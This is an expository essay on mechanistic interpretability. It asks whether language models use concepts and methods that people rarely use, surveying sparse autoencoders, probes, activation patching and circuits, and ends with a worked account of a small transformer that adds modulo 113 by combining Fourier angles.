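# Whether language models use concepts and methods that people rarely use, and how to search for them

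## Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It gets its abilities from training, in which an algorithm runs the network on enormous amounts of text and, after each guess at the next word, adjusts billions of numbers (the parameters) to make the right word slightly more likely. Nobody designs the procedures that the model learns, so nobody knows in advance what they are or whether they match the concepts and methods that people use for the same job. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, provides the tools for finding out.

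Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, can answer questions like "what month is six months after August?" A person might reach the correct answer, February, by counting along the months, by remembering that August is month eight, adding six and subtracting twelve, or by knowing that August and February are half a year apart. All three methods give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model uses any of them. The model's mistakes help only a little. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model gets 82% of such questions right when they ask for at most twelve months ahead, and that most of the errors come when the answer runs past December. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) asked for up to 95 months ahead and found that the model was always right when the answer fell within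 the same year, but right only 36.3% of the time overall. Questions that run past December, such as August plus six, are therefore harder for the model, but each of the three methods has a step that could go wrong there.

The next step is to look inside the model. A researcher can read every parameter and record every intermediate number, which is far more than any neuroscientist can get from a brain. But as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out, having all these numbers is not the same as having an explanation. Knowing how the model's parts fit together helps in finding one.

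### How a transformer processes text

Almost all well-known language models are transformers. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table that gives it a vector (a list of numbers). According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), this list has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds its output to the vector.

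The adding is what makes the whole thing tractable. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. There is one for each token, and at any point it equals the token's original vector plus the sum of everything that the layers so far have written into it. If $x^l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, then, in the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, and ignoring a rescaling step,

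$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer and one token position. (For a single neuron it is a single number.)

The attention half of a layer moves information between tokens through several attention heads that run in parallel. For the current token, a head computes a short vector called a query. For that token and every earlier one, it computes two more short vectors, a key and a value. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head adds to the current token's stream. The model predicts the next word from the last token's stream. In the August question, that stream contains information about "six" and "August" only because attention heads have copied it there.

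The other half is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token at a time and typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Neuron $j$ has a list of input weights $k_j$ and a list of output weights $v_j$. It computes $s_j = \sigma(x \cdot k_j)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that lets large positive values through and mostly blocks negative ones, and then adds $s_j v_j$ to the stream. So a neuron measures how far the stream points in one direction and, if it is far enough, pushes the stream in another. In many newer models, including Llama, each neuron takes two such measurements and multiplies them before adding the result to the stream.

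After the last layer, one more matrix turns the last token's stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input or context that a model represents internally, such as the text mentioning August or the sentence being in French. A stricter definition is hard to give. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures like cat-plus-car. The second, "any property that people can understand", would exclude properties that people haven't discovered. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, might rely on a chemical pattern that no chemist has noticed, for example. They settled on the third, properties to which a large enough network would reliably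 dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. Their reason for rejecting the second definition matters most here, because requiring features to be human concepts would rule out unfamiliar ones before anyone looked for them.

The standard hypothesis about how models store features is that each one is a direction in the space of activations. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and have directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$, the activation is

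$$a_1 W_1 + a_2 W_2 + \dots$$

The classic evidence comes from word vectors: subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The hypothesis is only about how properties are stored, so the computation that gets from the text to the strength $a_1$ can be arbitrarily complicated. Some properties need more than one direction. A position on a circle, for example, needs two, one for its sine and one for its cosine.

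In language models, a feature rarely seems to have a neuron to itself, and a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than its activations have dimensions. Elhage and Hume's team showed this in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

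This arrangement makes features interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is about 0.31, so a feature present at full strength also looks like its neighbour present at 31%. The network can still work because two features seldom occur together and a threshold can remove weak false readings. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is proven for toy networks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats superposition in full-sized models as a useful working hypothesis that may turn out to be wrong.

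### Sparse autoencoders

Suppose an activation really is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. Then one can try to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that does this by learning to take activations apart and put them back together. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for each candidate feature $i$ from an activation $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

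Here $e_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from those strengths and a learned direction $d_i$ for each feature, plus a constant $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

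The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every feature in use and is weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce it by making all the strengths tiny and all the directions long. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could spread each activation over thousands of meaningless pieces, because its dictionary is usually 16 to 128 times larger than the activation.

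The formulas are from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The team trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Training doesn't label the features, so someone has to read the passages that activate a feature most and propose a description. They then have to check that the description fits the input when the feature is strongly active, and that changing the feature changes what the model writes.

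Such a dictionary may not be a reliable guide to the model's concepts. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In their largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that broad, frequent features can absorb narrower ones during training. In a search for unfamiliar concepts, the unexplained variation may contain some of them, and a strange entry in the dictionary may be an artifact of the autoencoder that the model never uses.

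### Probes and interventions

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features without anyone choosing them in advance. To build a probe, by contrast, a researcher picks a property, gathers texts with and without it, records the model's activations on them, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe learns a direction $w$ and an offset $b$, and classifies the property as present when $w \cdot x + b$ is positive, where $x$ is the activation vector. If the property is a quantity, such as a number in the text, the researcher trains a regression instead of a classifier.

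The best-known example, which Beckmann and Queloz retell, is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the board. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg trained 64 probes on its activations, one per square, and used them to read the state of the board almost perfectly.

A successful probe shows only that a model's activations correlate with a property. The information is there, but the model may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes three digits and outputs their sum. Its middle layer has three parts, which hold, in order, the sum of the first two digits, the sum of all three, and the last digit. The output copies the second part and ignores the others.

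When the network receives 1, 2 and 3, its parts hold 3, 6 and 3, and it outputs 6. A probe on the first part reads the sum of the first two digits without error, but the network doesn't use that part to compute its answer. We can test this by running the network on 4, 5 and 6, where the first part holds 9, and copying that 9 into the first run. The output stays at 6, whereas it would change to 9 + 3 = 12 if the network added the third number to the sum in the first part, as a person would.

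Copying an activation from one run into another in this way is called activation patching. It is one kind of intervention, a deliberate change to a model's internals to see the effect. Ablation is a cruder intervention that sets a part to zero, or to its average value, to see what breaks. In the little adder, zeroing the first part breaks nothing, and zeroing the second turns the output to 0. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the stream, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$, while the model writes. A version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up this way named the bridge when asked about the most calorific food at McDonald's.

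Patching can also locate where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" until "Seattle" became unlikely, then restored the clean activations one layer and one token at a time to see which ones made "Seattle" likely again. The ones that did were MLP activations at the words "Space Needle" in early layers and attention activations at the last token in later layers.

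Probes can mislead in full-sized models, as they can with the adder. A probe finds the months arranged in a circle in Llama, but Feucht and colleagues present evidence that the model does month sums without relying on that circle. Othello-GPT, by contrast, does seem to use its representation of the board. When researchers edited the activations to change the state of a square, the model's moves changed to fit the edited board.

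Interventions can also mislead. Ablation can miss a part that matters, because models sometimes contain spare parts for the same job, or other parts take over when one is silenced. Steering can make a feature seem more important than it is. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B that earlier work had linked to not recognising a name. Strong steering along it raised the share of "I don't know" answers to questions about obscure names from 33% to 79%. But setting the feature near the top of its normal range at the last token of the name moved the share by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Patching in its values from matched questions reproduced only 12% of the natural difference between known and unknown names. In the same test, a set of 147 grammar features in a much smaller model reproduced about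 95% of the difference it was supposed to explain.

Changing a feature's activation by a large amount can produce behaviour that the feature has little to do with in ordinary use. Patching in naturally occurring activations is the better test, though the result is still a matter of degree.

### Circuits

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. The standard simple example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer model that had attention heads and no MLPs. It continues repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" has occurred in a text and "Michael" comes up again, the circuit makes "Jordan" more likely. When the model processes the first "Jordan", a head in the first layer writes a mark into that token's stream showing that the preceding token was "Michael". At the second "Michael", a head in the second layer computes a query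 that matches this mark and copies "Jordan" as the prediction. The same two heads work for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so the circuit is a general method, not a stored fact about basketball.

Researchers looking for unfamiliar concepts and methods must therefore choose whether to list only what a model represents or also trace how it gets from one representation to the next. Listing takes less work. One training run of a sparse autoencoder yields millions of candidate features, whereas each intervention on a circuit typically needs its own run of the model. Attribution graphs automatically chart how features influence one another on a single prompt, but even these take work to read. However, a list can mislead researchers about the model's method. A list of what Geiger's adder represents would include the sum of the first two digits, which suggests the schoolbook procedure,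 but the network adds all three at once. The August question raises the same problem in a bigger model. Features for "August", "six" and "February" would fit counting, subtraction or memory equally well, and only the path between them can distinguish these methods.

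## What would count as a concept or method that people rarely use

Whether a method is unusual depends on which people a researcher compares the model with, how those people reach the same answer, and how strange a method must be to count. A researcher could therefore trace every step by which Llama gets from "August" and "six" to "February" and still not know whether its method is unusual.

### Four grades of unfamiliarity

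Some concepts are unfamiliar only because a language has no word for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and cosiness in company, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that develops only over time. English has no single word for either, but a sentence can explain each one, so a feature that nobody can label in one word may still be ordinary.

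Other concepts have names and textbooks, but mostly specialists use them. Examples include Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal down into waves of different periods, and residue arithmetic, which replaces a whole number with its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. With 3, 5 and 7 as the divisors, 23 becomes (2, 3, 2) and 41 becomes (2, 1, 6). Adding each pair of remainders and dropping any full multiples of that pair's divisor gives (1, 4, 1). The only number from 0 to 104 with those remainders is 64, which is 23 + 41. (The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a unique answer below 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, because no two of the divisors share a factor.) The method never carries anything from one column to the next. Mathematicians have known it for centuries, but people don't use it for everyday addition.

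A concept can also be new to everyone and still learnable. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In one of their positions, most players would capture on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 and starts to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Four top grandmasters got better at finding moves of this kind after studying AlphaZero's choices.

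Finally, a concept is untranslatable if people couldn't grasp it even with effort and a good explanation. Nobody has confirmed an example, but *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical ones. One is a set of internal states that can be swapped for one another with little effect on the rest of the model's computation, though nobody can work out what the states have in common. Researchers could locate the set, measure it and intervene on it without ever being able to say what it means.

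In practice it would be very hard to tell an untranslatable concept from one that people haven't learned yet, because even many failed attempts to explain a concept might only show that the explainers explained it badly. One good explanation would be enough to show that people can learn it.

We can reasonably call a concept or method unfamiliar if a model uses it and people rarely or never do, whether or not they could learn it. By that standard, adding by remainders is unfamiliar, but *gezelligheid* isn't, because the Dutch use the concept all the time.

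### Human concepts and machine concepts

The usual picture is two overlapping circles, a diagram that Been Kim of Google DeepMind introduced in 2022. In Schut and colleagues' version, $H$ is roughly what people know and $M$ is roughly what a machine knows. The overlap $M \cap H$ is what both know, $H - M$ is what only people know, and $M - H$ is what only the machine knows. They think that most interpretability research has tried to fit all of $M$ into the overlap. They count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as part of $M - H$, along with new knowledge, so an unusual combination of familiar chess ideas would qualify.

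One definition of a concept is a "unit of knowledge", meaning information that helps with some task, with everything irrelevant removed. The test is whether passing it on to another agent helps that agent with the task. The agent can be another AI, so a concept could pass this test even if no person can learn it.

Hewitt and colleagues apply the same circles to language models, but they expect that even the concepts in the overlap would differ between people and machines on careful inspection. For instance, OpenAI researchers found a single neuron whose activity matched the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt's team would rather call its concept "sentiment$_M$", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. This is sensible, but it makes the size of $M - H$ depend on how exact a match the researcher demands, ranging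 from nearly everything in a model if the match must be perfect to very little if a rough match will do.

They also consider the objection that existing words are enough because people can always describe a new idea with a longer phrase. They concede that such a description may exist for any concept, but point out how awkward life would be without the word "house", which also gives us "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument for coining new words, but it doesn't show that some concepts can't be described.

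Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a narrower boundary. They write $C_M$ for the concepts a machine can understand and $C_H$ for those a person can. Some of the concepts in $C_M \setminus C_H$ (in the first set but not the second) will become clear to people with effort, translation or a good explanation. They call the rest, which are effectively untranslatable, alien concepts. They conjecture that general intelligences built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. This could be true of a model with thousands of alien concepts, as long as those concepts did nothing important.

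They call the broader idea the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of an intelligence in a suitable class, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Their inspiration is the physicist David Deutsch's analogy with computers. Any universal computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any intelligence above some threshold can understand any other, given enough time, memory aids and good explanations.

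Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they give no arguments for the conjecture, and they leave the classes of intelligence for others to define. They state it because interpretability research seems to depend on it. If people can't understand most of a model's concepts, it isn't clear how the research could continue. That is a reason to hope the conjecture is true, but it isn't evidence for it. The analogy is also weaker than it looks, because a person with enough time and paper could simulate Llama perfectly by doing every multiplication by hand, without understanding how it adds six months to August.

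Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to go looking for the concepts that Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope are rare. For them, $M$ is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and $H$ is the part of $M$ that has an adequate counterpart among human concepts. (So their $H$, unlike Schut's, leaves out anything that people know and the model doesn't.) What remains is

$$X = M \setminus H,$$

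and its members are "xeno-representations". To belong to $M$ at all, a distinction has to be stable across contexts and play a part in the model's computation, which rules out noise and accidental correlations.

It isn't entirely clear how strange something must be to belong to $X$. Their mildest hypothetical example is a feature that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a certain letter pattern. Nobody has a name or a use for this, but they say people could describe it completely, so it's hard to see why it lacks an adequate human counterpart. The strangest examples are structures spread over many layers, which researchers could identify only by their effects and their relations to other structures. $X$ therefore seems to include merely odd concepts as well as alien ones.

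Their best argument for looking for unfamiliar concepts is that current search methods favor familiar ones. Probes and many other methods start from a concept that a researcher has chosen. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers tend to judge its results by whether people can name them. It's therefore no surprise that interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts. I think this argument weakens the evidence against models using unfamiliar concepts, but it provides no evidence that they do.

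### An argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that a model has more possible internal distinctions than people could ever describe. Take the model's state at one point in its computation to be its list of activations, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$, and let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of all possible states. A property is then any subset of $\mathcal{Z}$, namely the states in which the property holds. "The French feature is above 0.5" picks out one such subset. The argument goes like this:

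1. Every description, whether in English, mathematics or code, is a finite string of symbols. It's possible to put all such strings in one endless list (with a finite alphabet, shortest first and then alphabetically), so there are only countably many of them.
2. Each string describes at most one property, so there are at most countably many describable properties.
3. If the activations can be any real numbers, $\mathcal{Z}$ is infinite, and by Cantor's theorem an infinite set has uncountably many subsets. To see why, take any list of properties $P_1, P_2, \dots$ and any sequence of different states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ Build a new property $Q$ that contains $s_k$ exactly when $P_k$ doesn't. $Q$ differs from every $P_k$ on at least one state, so it isn't on the list.
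4. Some properties therefore have no description at all.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a real network has a finite number of states, $N$, and $2^N$ properties. Three neurons that can each be on or off have 8 states and 256 properties. A hundred such neurons have about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ states. You could describe a property of these neurons by marking each state as in or out, but that would take $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ bits, far more than all the computers in the world can store. Most of the properties cannot be described in many fewer bits.

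The mathematics is right, but we can learn very little about trained models from it. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these subsets are arbitrary divisions of the state space that the network never tracks, and that which ones a trained model uses is an empirical question. The temperature of a cup of tea also has uncountably many properties if any set of temperatures counts as one, but that doesn't mean tea contains alien concepts.

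The argument also may not help identify unfamiliar concepts in language models, because a trained network is itself a finite description. Llama-3.1-8B fits into about 16 gigabytes, and those gigabytes, together with the code that runs them, specify every property the model computes. So none of its concepts is indescribable. The important question is whether a concept has a description that is short enough to use and built from ideas people already have, and counting strings can't answer it.

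### Which people, and which of their methods

The standard also needs a comparison class. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Under this broad definition, residue arithmetic is a human concept, so a model that added by remainders would not count as using a non-human one. Freiesleben also points out that the boundary changes over time, since "smartphone" wasn't a human concept a hundred years ago.

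A stricter comparison with what most people use is also difficult, because people use different concepts and methods. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that concepts vary across cultures and languages, and that a model's concepts may lean towards those that dominate its training data. Even arithmetic varies with language. Basque speakers, who say 35 as "twenty and fifteen", work out 20 + 15 faster than 25 + 10, even when the problem is written in digits.

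The comparison also has to be about a particular task. Sound engineers use Fourier analysis every day, but they don't use it to add 36 and 59. If a language model did, it would be using an unfamiliar method based on a familiar concept.

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any system that processes information can be understood at three levels, a distinction that Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to neural networks. The computational level is the task, such as adding two numbers. The algorithmic level is how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps take it from one to the other. The implementation level is the physical machinery. The algorithmic level is the useful one to compare when looking for methods that people rarely use. A model and a person who both add correctly get 95 for 36 + 59, so comparing tasks can't reveal an unfamiliar way of adding. Models run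 on computer chips and people don't, so if we compared machinery, every method a model uses would count as unfamiliar.

Psychologists have long agreed that adults solve most sums of two single digits by remembering the answer, according to *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* (Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2020).

Neth and Payne (2025) describe several other methods in *Decade effects in mental addition*, and note that adults often split a sum into steps when the numbers are larger. For 3 + 6, people may count up six from three or, more efficiently, three from six. For 6 + 7, they often go up to ten first (6 + 4) and then add the remaining 3. For 48 + 25, they may round 48 to 50, add 25 and take away 2. Skilled abacus users move beads on an imagined abacus, and their mistakes are those a misplaced bead would cause.

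Several of these methods depend on how we write numbers. When Neth and Payne had 21 students add lists of digits in their heads, lists were easier if the running total reached a round number exactly. But round numbers are special only in base ten. In residue arithmetic with 3, 5 and 7, stopping at 40 is no more convenient than stopping at 41.

Still, people may be wrong about which method they use. Thevenot and Barrouillet themselves argue, against the memory view, that adults could solve small sums by a very fast, automatic form of counting. If they are right, someone who feels they just know the answer to 3 + 2 may have counted.

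Recordings from neurons haven't yet revealed the steps the brain takes in arithmetic. *Recruitment of the premotor cortex during arithmetic operations by the monkey* describes cells in a monkey's brain related to addition and subtraction. Many of these cells later represented hand movements, with addition tied to the right hand and subtraction to the left. It also cites evidence that neurons in the human medial temporal lobe respond to the arithmetic rule in use, however the problem is written. We can use such findings to identify which operation is under way, but not to determine whether the brain is counting, recalling or doing something that nobody has reported.

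### A code that brains use and people don't notice

Neuroscientists know much more about the code for navigation, and it looks nothing like what people report. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region important for memory and navigation. As an animal walks around a flat area, each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular lattice. Grid cells belong to groups called modules. The lattices in a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another, so together they cover the whole area.

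One module therefore indicates where the animal is within one repeat of the pattern (its phase), but not which repeat it is in, just as a clock's minute hand shows the minutes but not the hour. A second module with a different spacing gives a second phase, which rules out many of the possible positions. According to *Efficient and flexible representation of higher-dimensional cognitive variables with grid cells*, the distance over which the combined code stays unambiguous grows exponentially with the number of modules.

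In one dimension, this is close to residue arithmetic. If three modules repeat every 3, 5 and 7 metres, an animal 23 metres along a track has phases of 2, 3 and 2 metres, and no other whole-metre position on a 105-metre track has the same three. If the animal walks another 41 metres, each phase advances by 41 metres, wrapping around at its own period, and the phases become 1, 4 and 1 metres. These are the remainders of 64, so the animal has in effect added 23 and 41 using remainders. *From A to Z*, a review of grid cells and navigation, reports numerical analyses showing that grid cells can work as this kind of number system.

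The code tolerates some error, which matters because real positions aren't whole metres and real neurons are noisy. *Advantages and detection of phase coding in the absence of rhythmicity* simulated five modules with 200 cells in total and recovered an animal's position with a median error under two centimetres. But on a track of about 50 metres, the estimate based on firing rates was occasionally wrong by half a metre or more.

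People have grid cells too. *Grid-like Processing of Imagined Navigation* (Horner, Bisby and colleagues, 2016) found grid-like signals in brain scans of people both when they moved through a virtual environment and when they only imagined doing so. People who imagine a route are not aware of working with phases. *Determinantal point process attention over grid cell code supports out of distribution* cites evidence of grid-like codes for the frequency of sounds and for concepts that vary along two dimensions.

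A phase is a position on a circle, so a grid module closely resembles a Fourier feature, which represents a number $n$ by the sine and cosine of $2\pi n/T$ for some period $T$. This shows that human brains can use a code that is unfamiliar to human thought, though not that people add numbers with grid cells. Anyone who claims that a model has an unfamiliar method should say whether they mean unfamiliar to human thought or absent from human brains. Comparing a model's method with those that people can report and teach is easier, because nobody knows yet what all the brain's neurons are doing.

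### Whether networks learn human concepts at all

I have assumed so far that networks have at least some human concepts, but not everyone agrees. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) lists the belief that deep networks "accidentally" learn human concepts as one of the field's misconceptions. It gives several reasons for doubt. Some training techniques deliberately stop a network from relying on individual neurons. Removing a neuron that seems to represent wings barely affects how well a network recognises birds. People also share concepts partly because they need to communicate with one another, a need that networks have not had.

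Freiesleben surveys the evidence and concludes that networks probably learn both human concepts and concepts that people don't use. As evidence for human concepts, researchers have found that some image classifiers rely on colours such as red to recognise fire engines. Networks can also reuse what they learned on one task for another, so they must have learned something general, though perhaps not human concepts. The evidence for other concepts includes adversarial examples, such as a photo of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for people to see. At least some of the features behind such mistakes are useful for prediction. For example, a certain texture may be an excellent sign that a picture shows a sweater, even though people recognise sweaters by their shape. Freiesleben speculates that, for prediction alone, the useful concepts that people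 don't use outnumber those that they do.

Other philosophers in the survey disagree about what to call the result. Tim Räz finds the evidence for human concepts in individual units compelling. Florian Boge thinks networks learn only stand-ins, which can replace a concept in some contexts but don't capture its meaning or its relations to other concepts. He also thinks, however, that some of these could stand in for scientific concepts that people haven't discovered.

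Much of this evidence comes from image classifiers and applies only partly to language models. A network that predicts human writing learns from people's communication, so the argument that it doesn't need shared concepts is much weaker. The evidence about single neurons is also weaker than it seems, because superposition would spread a concept over many neurons. Removing one of them might then have little effect even if the network uses the concept all the time. Some features of language models, such as the grammar features that Che and Li tested, also pass strict causal tests.

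Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing it must take away or change what the concept does. In Freiesleben's example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can't add without it. But a network could meet both conditions whether it counted, carried digits or added remainders. It would have the human concept of addition in every case, but only some of these methods are ones people use.

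## How a small network adds by combining angles

One way around this problem is to study a network small enough for researchers to trace the whole path from two numbers to their sum. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this with a transformer trained only to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. They found that the network turns each number into angles and adds the angles. Later work on addition in networks, including pretrained language models, builds on this finding.

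In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around after a fixed count. Months wrap around after 12, so August plus six months is February. Nanda's network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It read two numbers and an equals sign, such as "50 80 =", and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Each number was a single token with its own learned vector, so the network had no digits and no advance information about the order of the numbers. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

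### From angles to a sum

The network represents each number as a position on a circle with 113 evenly spaced marks. At frequency $k$, the number $n$ sits $k \times n$ marks round from the start, at the angle $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network stores this position as a Fourier feature, $(\cos w_k n, \sin w_k n)$, for several frequencies at once.

It then needs the position of $a+b$. If $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$ are the angles of the two numbers, their sum sits at the angle $A+B$, and two identities from school trigonometry give its coordinates:

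$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

Finally, it compares this position with that of every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c$$

For a given $c$, $\cos w_k c$ and $\sin w_k c$ are fixed numbers, so the network can store them in its output weights and this step is only a weighted sum. The score of $c$ is the sum of $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ over all the frequencies. Each of these cosines reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113. The network never has to subtract 113, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns and return to the same point.

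Take 50 + 80 at frequency 14. The number 50 sits 14 × 50 = 700 marks round, which is six full turns and 22 marks, or 70.1°. The number 80 sits 1,120 marks round, which is nine full turns and 103 marks, or 328.1°. Their coordinates are about (0.34, 0.94) and (0.85, −0.53). The identities give

$$\cos w_{14}(130) \approx 0.34 \times 0.85 - 0.94 \times (-0.53) \approx 0.79$$
$$\sin w_{14}(130) \approx 0.94 \times 0.85 + 0.34 \times (-0.53) \approx 0.62$$

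This is the point at 38.2°. The number 17 is at the same point, because it is 14 × 17 = 238 marks round, which is two full turns and 12 marks. 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113, so 17 is the correct answer.

The awkward part is multiplying cosines by one another, since a layer's weights can only add up its inputs. Attention offers one way to do it. A head multiplies each token's value by an attention weight, and both can depend on the numbers. In Nanda's network, the weight that each head put on the first number was close to

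$$0.5 + \alpha(\cos A - \cos B) + \beta(\sin A - \sin B)$$

for some constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Multiplying this by a value that contains $\cos A$ or $\sin B$ gives the required kind of product. Two of the heads did this, one for frequency 35 and one for frequency 52. The other two mainly made the original sines and cosines larger, so the products for the remaining frequencies must have come from the MLP.

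### Why one frequency isn't enough

At frequency 14, the numbers 9 and 25 sit one mark either side of 17, the right answer. Each scores the cosine of 360°/113, or 0.9985, while 17 scores 1. Another frequency wouldn't widen this gap of about 0.0015, because 113 is prime and so every frequency puts some pair of numbers one mark away from the right answer.

But different frequencies have different near misses. At frequency 35, 9 and 25 are almost opposite 17 and score −0.99. The network in question relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it gave them all equal weight, the scores for 50 + 80 would look like this:

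| Frequencies | Score of 17 | Closest rivals | Rivals' score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 9 and 25 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 1 and 33 | 1.955 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 65 and 82 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| all five | 5 | 1 and 33 | 2.59 | 2.41 |

To make 17 ten times as likely as the next most likely answer, the network needs a gap of about 2.3 between their logits. The five frequencies together already produce a gap that large. With frequency 14 alone, the network would have to multiply the cosine by about 1,500, which Nanda's training procedure discouraged by penalising large weights.

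### How the researchers found it

The first clue came when Tom Lieberum, one of the team, built a minimal version of the task and noticed that the numbers inside the network were periodic. If you plot a neuron's activation for every pair of inputs, it rises and falls in regular waves as either input increases.

A Fourier transform, the natural tool for waves, measures how much of each frequency a pattern contains. The team applied it to the table of number vectors and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength. Later parts of the network used five of those six. The team then looked at the matrix that turns MLP activations into scores. It consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder was less than 0.55% of its size.

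So they read the MLP activations along each of those ten directions. Along the one for $\cos w_{14}c$, they found roughly

$$44.6\cos A\cos B - 43.6\sin A\sin B$$

where $A$ and $B$ are again the angles of the two numbers. This is very nearly 44 times the formula for $\cos(A+B)$. The other nine directions gave similar results, with a single sine or cosine of $w_k(a+b)$ explaining 93% to 98% of the variation.

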